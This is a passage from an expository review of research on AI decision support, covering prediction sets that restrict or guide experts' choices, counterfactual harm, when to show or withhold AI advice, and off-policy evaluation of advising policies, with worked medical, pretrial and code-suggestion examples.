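The best threshold depends on how people choose, which a hospital cannot know in advance. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) treat each possible threshold as an action for a bandit algorithm. Their 120 calibration images allow 120 different thresholds, and a standard bandit would have to try each one separately.

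Their method learns about many thresholds from one choice. It can do so because the sets are nested, meaning that raising the threshold only ever adds answers. For a blurred photograph of a dog, the possible sets might be:

- cat
- cat, dog
- cat, dog, bear
- cat, dog, bear, bird

The method also assumes that removing wrong answers never turns a correct choice into an error. Suppose someone sees the third set and correctly picks "dog". Under this assumption, they would also have been right with the second set. They would have been wrong with the first, which has no dog in it, so only the result for the fourth is unknown. If they instead pick wrongly from the third set, they would also have been wrong with the fourth, and only the result for the second is unknown. The algorithm always tries the middle one of the remaining thresholds, so each choice gives it the result for at least half of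 them. It can therefore get a result for all 120 thresholds from about seven choices.

Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the same person cannot make a first choice from two different sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with smaller sets that contain the correct answer. It held for all but the easier images, which nearly everyone got right. The method also worked fairly well when the assumption was violated. When the researchers shuffled right and wrong choices between sets for every image, the threshold the method found gave accuracy 3.8% below the best.

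### Strict sets against optional sets

In the same study, Straitouri and colleagues compared the strict design with a lenient one, which added an "Other" button for answers outside the set. In the experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. They found that the strict design gave higher accuracy than the lenient one across the range of thresholds that performed well. With a good threshold, people using strict sets were also more accurate than the classifier alone.

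Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the difference by counting two kinds of cases under the lenient design. People who got the answer wrong when the set contained it always outnumbered people who found the right answer when the set lacked it. This count overstates the harm of the "Other" button, because some people in the first group must have picked a wrong answer from inside the set, which they could also have done under the strict design. The direct comparison of accuracy does not have this problem.

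The comparison may still favor strict sets more than a study in a hospital would. The participants were online workers who saw the same picture as the classifier, so they had no private information to justify choosing an answer outside the set. A doctor who has examined the patient often has such information. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the strict design to groups, in which each selected expert chooses from the narrowed set.

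### Why conformal sets are not the most helpful ones

Conformal sets add answers in order of the model's probabilities, regardless of which answers people confuse. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show that this can lead to more mistakes. In one of their examples, recast here in medical terms, a patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, a 35% chance of heart failure and a 25% chance of a blood clot. If the illness is pneumonia, the doctor guesses at random among the answers offered. The doctor never confuses heart failure with a blood clot but, when all three answers are offered, mistakes each of them for pneumonia 40% of the time.

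| Set | Chance that the doctor is right |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% |
| Pneumonia, heart failure | 41% |
| Pneumonia, heart failure, blood clot | 49% |
| Heart failure, blood clot | 60% |

The best set leaves out pneumonia, the most likely illness. Without that distraction, the doctor always recognizes the other two. No conformal set based on these probabilities could do this, because it would have to include pneumonia first.

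De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of possible answers grows. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can even guarantee a set that is within a smaller factor than L of the best, where L is the number of possible answers. A set containing only the most likely answer is always within a factor of L, because that answer has at least a 1 in L chance of being right. A computer can check all 65,535 possible sets for a list of 16 answers, but not for a list of hundreds of diagnoses.

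For longer lists, the researchers propose a greedy algorithm. For every k, it takes the model's top k answers and builds a set by repeatedly adding the one that gives the highest estimated accuracy. It keeps the best set it finds. The estimates use a table of how often people working alone confuse each pair of answers. If these estimates are correct, the algorithm never does worse than conformal prediction.

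The researchers tested it on the noisy photographs with a simulated person, whose errors matched those of real people.

| Noise level | Person alone | AI alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

In one test, the greedy sets performed as well as those found by checking every possible set, but they improved on conformal sets by at most 1.4 percentage points. In another, which used artificial data and less accurate simulated experts, the advantage reached almost 5 points. The simulated people in both tests chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, so gains with real people could be smaller.

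### When the set rules out a right answer

Restricting the doctor to heart failure and blood clot raises overall accuracy, but it guarantees an error for every patient with pneumonia. Alone, the doctor would have correctly diagnosed a third of those patients, or about 13 of every 100 patients overall. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call it *counterfactual harm* when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

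If removing wrong answers never causes an error, harm can occur only when the set omits the truth. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which

the person is right alone and the set omits the true answer.

A hospital can estimate the harm rate from records of unaided decisions, before any doctor uses the system. In the earlier example, the sets omit the true illness for 5 of every 100 patients. If the doctor alone would have been right about 2 of those 5, the harm rate is 2%, although overall accuracy rises from 70% to 81%.

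The estimate is less useful if the assumption holds only on average. Some doctors who would have been right alone might then choose wrongly from a set that contains the truth, as long as at least as many others improve. Only doctors who would have been wrong alone can improve, so the harm rate could be higher by up to the share of cases in which the doctor is wrong alone and the set contains the truth. In the example, that share is 27%, so the harm could be from 2% to 29%. Straitouri and colleagues also often found a large gap between the two limits in their data.

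Under the stronger assumption, the researchers can keep expected harm below a chosen limit. They pick a threshold for which

(number of harmful cases in the calibration data + 1) / (n + 1)

does not exceed the limit. With 199 recorded cases and a limit of 2%, the threshold may cause at most three harmful cases. The limit applies to the average, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients. It also treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad.

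In tests on the noisy photographs with five classifiers, every threshold that restricted people's choices caused some harm. A 1% limit on harm ruled out the thresholds with the highest accuracy. But optional advice can also make good judgments worse, as it did in the pretrial data that Noti and Chen analyzed. A fair assessment of the harm from strict sets would therefore compare them with ordinary advice as well as with no advice.

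### Sets as optional advice

A hospital that does not want to restrict its doctors can show them a set and still let them choose any answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered randomized trial. Participants identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked alone, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. The researchers chose the thresholds so that both kinds of set would contain the correct answer about equally often.

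| Task | Top answer right | Top three contain the truth | Conformal set contains the truth | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers. People given sets were not always faster than people working alone. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the improvement to the varying size of the sets, which shows how uncertain the model is. But the conformal sets were also shorter on average, so people may have done better because they had fewer wrong answers to consider. The trial did not include a group that saw only the model's top answer, so it cannot show whether a set is better than an ordinary recommendation.

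There is also some evidence from clinicians. In a study that Straitouri and colleagues cite in their paper on harm, doctors and nurses who used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

### Refining the expert's own list

Alternatively, the expert can propose a set and the AI can edit it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, set two targets for such a system: the AI should rarely remove the correct answer from the expert's set, and it should often add the correct answer when the expert has missed it. They prove that the smallest sets that meet both targets use two thresholds, one for answers the expert listed and another for the rest.

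Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and asthma as possible diagnoses. The system might keep any listed illness that the model gives a probability of at least 2%, and add any other illness with a probability of at least 30%. It would then keep asthma at 8% because the doctor listed it, but would not add a blood clot at 12%. To set the two thresholds, the system divides its calibration cases by whether the expert's list contained the correct answer, then applies the conformal method to each group separately.

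On the noisiest photographs, sets of the two answers that people gave most often contained the truth 80% of the time. The edited sets contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 answers. The AI alone needed an average of 1.65 answers to reach 90%. For made-up patient records, the "expert" sets came from a rule-based diagnostic system, and a stronger AI improved them more. GPT-5 raised the share of sets that contained the truth from 87% to 93% while shortening them from an average of 1.95 diagnoses to 1.65. The older GPT-4o also reached 93%, but only by lengthening them to 3.14. Nobody made a final decision with any of these sets, so the results measure only the quality of the sets.

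Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to conversations in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* and tested it on 50 people. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and estimated how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI responded with its own set of numbers, based on a noisy version of the picture. Participants then got another brief look, revised their range, saw an updated set from the AI and gave a final range. They could ignore the AI throughout.

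Letting people answer outside the AI's set does not fully protect them from its mistakes, because they often abandon a right answer that the set omits. Under one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, compared with 5.1% when the set included it. Some of this gap may exist because the AI made its mistakes on harder pictures, where people were also less sure. But the researchers also randomly assigned people to versions with different limits on these omissions, and those with the looser limit abandoned right answers more often.

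This system adjusts its thresholds after every case, so it does not assume that people behave as they did in the calibration data. If the limit on harmful omissions is 5%, each omission raises the threshold 19 times as much as a case without one lowers it. Over T cases with a step size η, the omission rate can exceed the limit by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η at 0.1, that is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases. The guarantee applies only to what the AI shows and does not extend to people's decisions. The system must also receive the true answer after each case.

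### Sets of actions

The strict design can also restrict actions in a sequence of decisions. In a wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues, players chose which burning square of a forest to put out next. An AI agent scored every burning square, and players could choose only squares whose scores were close enough to the best. At the strictest threshold, players had to choose the square with the best score, and at the loosest they could choose any burning square.

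The researchers had 1,600 people play 16,000 games. With the best setting, which left players fairly few options, they did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. The researchers tried dozens of settings and picked the best one using results from the same games, which probably makes the small lead over the AI look larger than it is. The study did not include optional recommendations, so it cannot show that players needed the restriction, although a restriction does keep players from abandoning a good plan halfway.

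Sets of treatments raise a further difficulty because, while a patient has one true diagnosis, each treatment leads to its own outcome, and records show only the outcome of the treatment received. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) build a set of likely outcomes for each action and choose the action whose worst likely outcome is best. If recovery would take 4 to 14 days with one drug and 7 to 9 with another, their rule picks the second. They prove that this is the best cautious choice as long as the sets contain the outcome of the chosen action at the target rate. On data from an email-marketing experiment, the method gave better results than existing ones. Because the method chooses the action itself, the results do not show how well a doctor would choose from the same sets.

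### What the expert gives up

The direct evidence that restricting people improves their decisions comes mainly from one experiment with noisy photographs. Supporters of strict sets also point out that aircraft already prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

The restriction is also most dangerous when the model begins to fail. Suppose a hospital gets a new scanner, and the model's sets now contain the true illness only 80% of the time instead of 95%. If doctors still pick correctly from 85% of those sets, their accuracy falls to 68%, below the 70% they achieve alone. A doctor who sees that the right answer is missing cannot give it. The hospital may take longer to notice the fault, because its records contain only answers the system allowed. With optional sets, a rise in answers from outside the set would be an early warning.

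Accuracy also doesn't measure how harmful different errors are. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who judges skin conditions from photographs. The doctor may be right to follow up a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing the cancer is much worse. If the system drops every condition with a probability below 15%, it leaves out a melanoma with a probability of 8%. A doctor who saw the probabilities could still order a test.

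Better models produce shorter sets, which leave the doctor less to decide. If sets contain 1.5 answers on average and none is empty, at least half of them contain only one. Under the strict design, the AI makes the decision in those cases, though the doctor may still be responsible for it.

A hospital could instead let doctors choose an answer outside the set if they record a reason. The extra effort might discourage careless choices, and the recorded reasons would help the hospital find out what the model was missing. None of these studies tested this design, so they don't show how much of the strict design's accuracy it would keep.

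## How people react when advice appears only sometimes

Researchers usually estimate the value of showing advice by comparing people who never see an AI's advice with people who see it every time. But under an advising policy, a doctor sees advice for only some patients, may notice when it is missing, and usually can't choose when it appears. Any of these can change how the doctor decides.

Giacchetta and colleagues have to assume that a person's decision depends only on what they see in the current case. If people also react to how often advice appears, or to its absence, their error rates with and without advice can both shift once the policy is in use.

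### Rare advice gets a stronger response

Noti and Chen found such a reaction in the random-advice condition of their pretrial experiment. After a participant's first estimate in each case, the software had a 30% chance of showing the algorithm's estimate, unless the two were identical. Participants knew that the advice appeared at random. Some of the 200 people in this group saw more advice than others by chance, so the researchers could compare them.

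They measured the response in two ways. One was the acceptance rate, which here counts only cases in which people adopted the algorithm's exact estimate. The other was influence, or how far they moved toward it:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate).

If someone moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an estimate of 40%, the advice has an influence of 0.5. People who saw advice more often had lower acceptance rates (a correlation of −0.23) and were less influenced by it (−0.29). Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect*. They suspect that people grow used to constant advice, much as computer users stop noticing security warnings, and that rare advice seems more valuable.

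The correlations were modest, with the frequency of advice accounting for about 5% of the variation between people in acceptance and 8% in influence. Some of the link may have another cause. The software never showed an estimate identical to the participant's own, so people who had learned to imitate the algorithm saw less advice, and they may also have been readier to accept it.

The differences between conditions were much larger.

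| Condition | Cases with advice | Acceptance rate | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on advice | 100% | 31% | 0.32 |
| Random advice | 25% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Learned policy | 37% | 74% | 0.81 |
| Perfect timing | 39% | 72% | 0.79 |

Rarity may not explain this gap, because the wording also differed. In the three selective conditions, the advice was presented as coming from "your algorithmic assistant", and people either accepted it or edited their estimate. In the always-on condition, they saw the algorithm's prediction and could keep or update their own. Noti and Chen calculate that the scarcity effect could explain the gap if the pattern continued up to a frequency of 100%. But each case in the random-advice group had only a 30% chance of showing advice, so few people can have seen it on more than 40% of cases, and the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data.

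Under the learned policy, the message also warned participants that their estimate was likely to have a high error. Even so, they did not accept advice significantly more often than people in the random-advice group, who got no such warning.

### The effect under time pressure

The earlier of Swaroop and colleagues' two papers on treating fictional aliens, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, looked for the same effect. In its second experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers on the screen. One group saw a recommendation at the start of every puzzle. A mixed group randomly got a recommendation at the start, after their first answer, or not at all. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a wrong or second-best one.

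Without timers, people in the mixed group were more likely to follow a bad recommendation shown at the start than people who saw a recommendation at the start of every puzzle (p = 0.001). The researchers found no such difference when the puzzles were timed. Time pressure had already raised the rate at which the second group followed bad recommendations from 41% to 59%.

There is little evidence about each person. Someone in the mixed group without timers finished about 16 puzzles, of which about five came with a recommendation at the start and only about two with a bad one. The form of help also changed in the mixed group, so the rarity of advice was not the only difference.

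The researchers found no scarcity effect when recommendations appeared after people had given a first answer, the order Noti and Chen used. They suggest that people who had spent about a minute on a puzzle trusted their own answer more than Noti and Chen's participants did after about ten seconds on each defendant. If so, a radiologist who has studied a scan for several minutes may respond to rare advice much as they would to constant advice.

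### When more reliance helps

In the puzzle experiment, the extra reliance was harmful because the researchers measured it only on bad recommendations. In general, a stronger response to advice magnifies its effect, whether good or bad. Suppose a doctor cannot tell right advice from wrong, and showing advice rarely raises the chance that they accept it from 30% to 70%. If the model is right in 65% of the disagreements where it shows advice, the gain from showing it rises from 0.09 to 0.21 correct decisions per disagreement. If the model is right in only 40% of them, the loss grows from 0.06 to 0.14.

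Noti and Chen found that it matters which cases come with advice. The algorithm was closer to the outcome than the participant in 65% of the cases where the learned policy showed advice, compared with 52% when the software chose cases at random. People in the random-advice group accepted advice more than twice as often as those who always saw it, yet their predictions were less accurate overall. A hospital should therefore not take a rising acceptance rate as a sign that its policy is working.

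The frequency of advice also affected the estimates people made before seeing it. The algorithm never gave anyone a risk of zero. Participants who worked without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their average prediction. Zero made up only 2.2% of people's first estimates when advice always appeared, compared with 11.0% under the learned policy.

Changes in people's first estimates could make the policy less accurate, because it uses those estimates as an input and Noti and Chen trained it on people who never saw the algorithm. Over the session, participants' first estimates matched or beat the algorithm's accuracy more often, so the policy showed less advice. It still made the right choice about whether to show advice in 74% of cases.

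### Clinicians who were told a prediction was missing

Clinicians in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had to work with some of the advice missing. Each clinician treated nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Respiratory failure can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of them, so the clinicians decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

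Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition separately. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the deferral message in place of scores that the researchers had marked as harmful. The researchers also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of all those hidden, to imitate an imperfect filter. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the model had predicted that the condition was absent.

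The table covers only the conditions with predictions marked as harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Harmful predictions replaced by the message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatment but left the increase in missed treatment unchanged. The remaining gap in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatment was. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

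Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the check, clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, or that the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If a patient's pneumonia score is 85 and the heart failure score is missing, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group had scores removed without a message and none had all three scores hidden at once. Clinicians also always saw the patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with unaided decisions.

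The reaction may fade with experience. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with the message than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. But the clinicians who had used these tools were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test such differences reliably.

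### What to say when the AI abstains

Announcing that the AI has abstained can also help people. In an experiment by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, participants looked at photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether an animal was present. Many of the animals were distant or camouflaged. All 80 photographs were ones on which a model had deferred because its score fell in an uncertain range. For each photograph, participants saw one of four messages:

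- nothing about the model
- that the model had deferred
- the model's prediction
- that the model had deferred, along with its prediction

Each person judged 20 photographs with each message. Telling people that the model had deferred, while hiding its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy.

Hiding the prediction was likely to help in this test, because the researchers had balanced the photographs so that the model was right about only half of them. Announcing the deferral also helped, which is more surprising. Bondi and colleagues cite research showing that people can give a task more attention when it demands more, and a deferral may have prompted participants to search the picture more carefully.

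The clinicians may have reacted differently because they had to consider a missing score together with others that were still visible. Each photograph involved only one question, so hiding the prediction left no other AI output to compete for attention. The clinicians rated the affected patients as slightly harder to assess than they did without AI, but they still missed conditions.

### Advice people request and advice they are given

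The policies in these experiments gave people no way to ask for advice. Giacchetta and colleagues ran two studies to compare their policy with letting people choose when to see advice. They used the same two tasks as in their tests on recorded answers, with 272 people judging emails and 273 naming objects in photographs. Each person judged 20 items and did not learn which answers were right. Some received advice on items selected by the policy, while others could request it with a button. Advice was limited to either 6 or 14 items.

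| | Images, policy chooses | Images, person asks | Emails, policy chooses | Emails, person asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Answers that followed the advice | 91% | 93% | 85% | 96% |
| Items with advice, limit of 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Items with advice, limit of 14 | 14 | 6.0 | 9 | 6.4 |

The policy did significantly better than self-requested advice on images (p = 0.025), but not on emails. It may have done better on images only because it gave more advice. At the higher limit, it showed more than twice as many lists of candidate answers as people requested, in a task where such lists usually help. People also had a reason not to ask, because the five most accurate participants won a bonus and ties went to whoever had made fewer requests.

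Neither study had a group that always saw the list. In the recorded answers to the same kind of images, always showing the list gave about 85% accuracy, so such a group might have beaten both of the others. The studies also had no group that received advice at random. Giacchetta and colleagues left it out because they wanted to compare two complete strategies, and adding it would have required many more participants. Without it, we cannot tell from the studies whether the policy chose better items or only more of them.

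People's requests for advice matched the policy's choice of emails only somewhat more often than random requests would have. At the lower limit, 31% of requests were for emails the policy would also have chosen, compared with the 25% expected by chance. At the higher limit, the figures were 56% and 45%.

People followed unrequested advice on emails significantly less often than advice they had asked for. As a possible explanation, Giacchetta and colleagues point to evidence that people value outcomes more when they produce them themselves. A simpler explanation is that people ask for advice when they are unsure, while unrequested advice also reaches people who have already made up their minds. Comparing responses to the same emails, as the researchers did, does not remove this difference. But people in the policy group also reported less trust in the system, averaging 3.04 out of 5 compared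 with 3.32.

This reluctance probably made them less accurate. The advice in the comparison was right about 94% of the time. If people in the policy group had adopted the model's label every time they saw it, their accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. They also seemed to resist wrong labels more often than people who had asked for advice, but there were too few wrong labels to be sure.

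The results show no sign of a scarcity effect. People who received advice from the policy on five emails followed it 81% of the time, and those who received it on nine followed it 89% of the time. The studies were not designed to test this, and the emails with advice differed between the two groups.

### Announcing, asking and measuring again

A hospital that withholds advice has to decide whether to tell the doctor. In the sequential order, a doctor can record a judgment and move on without noticing that a score is missing. If a score normally appears beside every X-ray, an empty space will be noticeable even without a message.

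A message shown in place of advice should give the right reason for withholding it. In Giacchetta and colleagues' study, this message said that assistance was "not required". But at the lower limit, earlier participants had judged about 4 of the 15 emails with this message more accurately when they had advice. That count is rough, since it rests on about three earlier answers per email with advice and three without. Still, such a message could lead people to take less care with a difficult email, whereas the message in Bondi and colleagues' experiment may have made people look more carefully.

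When only one of several scores is unreliable, hiding all of them would avoid a misleading partial picture but would also withhold much useful advice. For the 23 patients affected in Jabbour and colleagues' study, it would have removed 41 predictions that were mostly correct, along with the 28 harmful ones. Requiring doctors to judge every condition explicitly is unlikely to be enough, because the clinicians in this study already had to rate how likely each one was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training on what a deferral means.

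A request button lets doctors get help when the policy failed to predict that they needed it, and each request is a sign that the doctor is probably unsure. But it also lets them see advice that the policy hid because it was likely to mislead. Suppose a doctor asks for hidden advice on films where their initial answer differs from the model's, and on those films the model is right 30% of the time and the doctor accepts its answer 90% of the time. Each such request then reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.36 on average. A hospital could allow requests where the policy hid advice only to save time or stay within a budget, and refuse them where it hid advice that was likely to mislead.

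Whatever the hospital chooses, it needs to measure behavior again after launch, comparing doctors who see advice with doctors who have it withheld, rather than with doctors who have no AI at all. Suppose doctors misread 20% of a certain kind of film when they have no AI and 21% when they see a score, so the policy hides the score. If they misread 24% of these films when a message tells them that the model has deferred, the policy should have shown the score.

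A new message, a request button or a change in how often advice appears could alter both error rates again, so measuring them once may not be enough. The hospital would also have to override the policy at random on some cases, as Modiste does when it explores, to see how doctors now decide when they get advice the policy would have hidden or don't get advice it would have shown.

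## Testing an advising policy on recorded decisions

A hospital that overrides its policy at random on some cases can also use the resulting records to estimate how often doctors would be right under a new policy, before that policy affects any patient. Estimating how a new policy would perform from data recorded under a different one is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes how content platforms use it to screen recommendation systems before trying them on users.

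### The missing decision

If a doctor saw the model's score and diagnosed pneumonia, the record does not show what the doctor would have decided without the score. Statisticians call these two decisions *potential outcomes*. A(1) is the decision the doctor would make with advice, and A(0) is the decision without it. Each record contains only one, so researchers have to estimate the value of showing advice for a type of case by comparing error rates in records with and without advice.

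The comparison is fair only under certain conditions. Giacchetta and colleagues list five, which in plain words are:

- Among cases that look alike in the records, it was as good as random which ones came with advice.
- Every type of case sometimes came with advice and sometimes without it.
- The people who decided with advice were comparable to those who decided without it.
- Advice on one case did not affect decisions on other cases.
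- "With advice" and "without advice" meant the same thing in the records as they will under the policy.

The first condition often fails when doctors choose for themselves when to see advice. Suppose half of a hospital's hard films are very faint, and advice raises doctors' accuracy from 40% to 60% on the faint films and from 70% to 80% on the others. Overall, advice raises accuracy on hard films from 55% to 70%. But if doctors ask for advice on 80% of the faint films and only 20% of the others, their accuracy will be 64% both with advice and without it. Unless the records note which films were faint, advice will seem to have no effect on accuracy.

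Software that decides at random when to show advice removes this problem. If it randomizes each doctor's cases separately, the decisions with and without advice also come from the same people. Randomization does not prevent spillover from one case to the next, though. A doctor who has just seen a subtle sign of pneumonia highlighted by the model may look for that sign on the next film, even though the software hides the score there.

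### Estimating a policy that nobody has used

Suppose a hospital has 400 records, half from hard films and half from easy ones, and its software showed advice on a random half of each type.

| Type of film | Right with advice | Right without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Easy | 82 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

Always showing advice would give an accuracy of 76%, the average of 70% on hard films and 82% on the others. Never showing it would give 71.5%. Showing advice only on hard films would give 79%, the average of 70% on those films with advice and 88% on the others without it, although no doctor has worked under that policy.

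The estimate is still uncertain. This policy differs from always-on advice only on easy films, where the gap between 88% and 82% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the hospital would need about 550 easy films with advice and 550 without, or roughly 2,200 records counting the harder films. It should also set some records aside for the final test, because if it compares many policies on the same records, the best result will be partly due to chance.

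### Weighting and correcting the records

*Inverse-propensity weighting* extends this calculation to records in which the chance of showing advice varied from case to case. For N records, the estimated accuracy of a new policy is

(1/N) × the sum of [new policy's chance of the recorded choice / old policy's chance of it] × r,

where r is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The policy that shows advice only on hard films can use the 100 hard films with advice and the 100 easy films without it. The old policy made each of those choices half the time, so each record gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The doctors were right on 70 + 88 = 158 of these films, and 158 × 2/400 is 79%.

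Rare choices get large weights. If the software had shown advice on only 20% of the 200 hard films, each of those 40 records would have a weight of 5. With 28 of the 40 right, the estimate would still be 79%, but two more errors among those records would lower it by 2.5 percentage points. If the software had never shown advice on hard films, there would be no records of that choice to weight.

A *doubly robust* estimate reduces this noise by starting from a model that predicts how often doctors are right. It then uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes. Each case contributes

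predicted accuracy under the new policy + weight × (r − predicted accuracy),

where the weight is zero if the recorded choice differs from the one the new policy would make. Suppose the model predicts 75% for hard films with advice and 85% for easy films without it, which gives an average of 80%. Doctors were right on 5 fewer of the 100 hard films than predicted and on 3 more of the 100 easy films. With a weight of 2, the corrections add up to −10 + 6 = −4, or −1% of the 400 records, which brings the estimate back to 79%.

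With enough records, a doubly robust estimate is accurate if either the model or the recorded chances of showing advice are right. When software chose at random whether to show advice, those chances are known exactly, so a poor model adds noise but not bias.

The number of records a test needs depends largely on the policy that made the recorded decisions. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly at random. The difference would be much smaller for a system that only shows or hides advice, but it could matter for one with many forms of help. Douglas and colleagues also prove that giving every option an equal chance is safest for designers who know neither which policy they will test nor how well each option works.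 A hospital with some idea of which option works better could use it more often, as long as it still used the other with a known probability. Fewer patients would then get the worse option, but the hospital would need more records to test policies that use that option.

### Judges and outcomes that nobody sees

A pretrial record shows the judge's decision either with advice or without it, but not both. When the judge requires cash bail, the record also doesn't show what the defendant would have done if released without bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare decisions with and without advice despite these missing outcomes.

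The data came from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Software used each defendant's age and criminal record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, then combined the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and recommendation for a random half of the hearings. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

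The judge could err by releasing someone on a signature bond who then broke the rules, or by requiring bail from someone who would have followed them. The second error never appears in the records. But because the hearings with scores were chosen at random, the share of defendants who would follow the rules on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these defendants when scores are available, the rest must have received unnecessary bail.

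| Of every 1,000 defendants (invented figures) | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then broke the rules | 190 | 175 |
| Signature bond, then kept to them | 550 | 545 |

In this example, the scores prevent 15 wrong releases and add 5 cases of unnecessary bail, so the judge makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 defendants. This comparison is possible even though the total number of errors remains unknown. A county that considered unnecessary bail three times as bad as a wrong release would see no net benefit.

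The method assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score, because that could change the defendant's behavior directly. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have broken the rules if released without it, even if bail would not have stopped them.

In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of hearings without the assessment and in about 76% with it. The assessment did not significantly change the error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for a policy that showed the assessment only where it helped. They used a doubly robust method to estimate how showing it would change the loss in each case, and chose the rule with the lowest total loss. For new crimes, the best rule withheld the assessment in the vast majority of cases, showing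 it only when the software flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were relatively high. Compared with never showing the assessment, this rule prevented about one error in 100 decisions.

This is weak evidence for selective advice, and the researchers describe their analysis of these interim data as an illustration of the method. They also considered only rules that change in one direction as risk rises, such as from hiding scores to showing them. That excludes McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to show high and low scores and hide the middle ones.

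The records provide less evidence about how the algorithm would do without a judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had released someone from whom the judge required bail. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the difference in errors between the algorithm and the judge, but throughout that range, following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did.

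### Hiding code suggestions

A system that always shows advice leaves no records of unaided decisions, but it does record which advice people rejected. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses such records from GitHub Copilot, which proposes code as a programmer types. In the data, 535 programmers at Microsoft saw about 169,000 suggestions over two weeks and rejected roughly four-fifths of them.

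In their theory, a suggestion should stay hidden if the chance that the programmer will accept it is below

(time to read it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit the code after accepting it).

If reading takes 5 seconds, waiting 1 second, writing 40 seconds and editing 10 seconds, the cutoff is 6/30, or 20%. But the researchers could not predict these times well. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers spent checking a suggestion. So they based the policy only on the predicted chance that the programmer would accept the suggestion. To save computing time, they sometimes made this prediction before Copilot had generated the suggestion.

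On records held out from the model's training, one version of the policy would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive version would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

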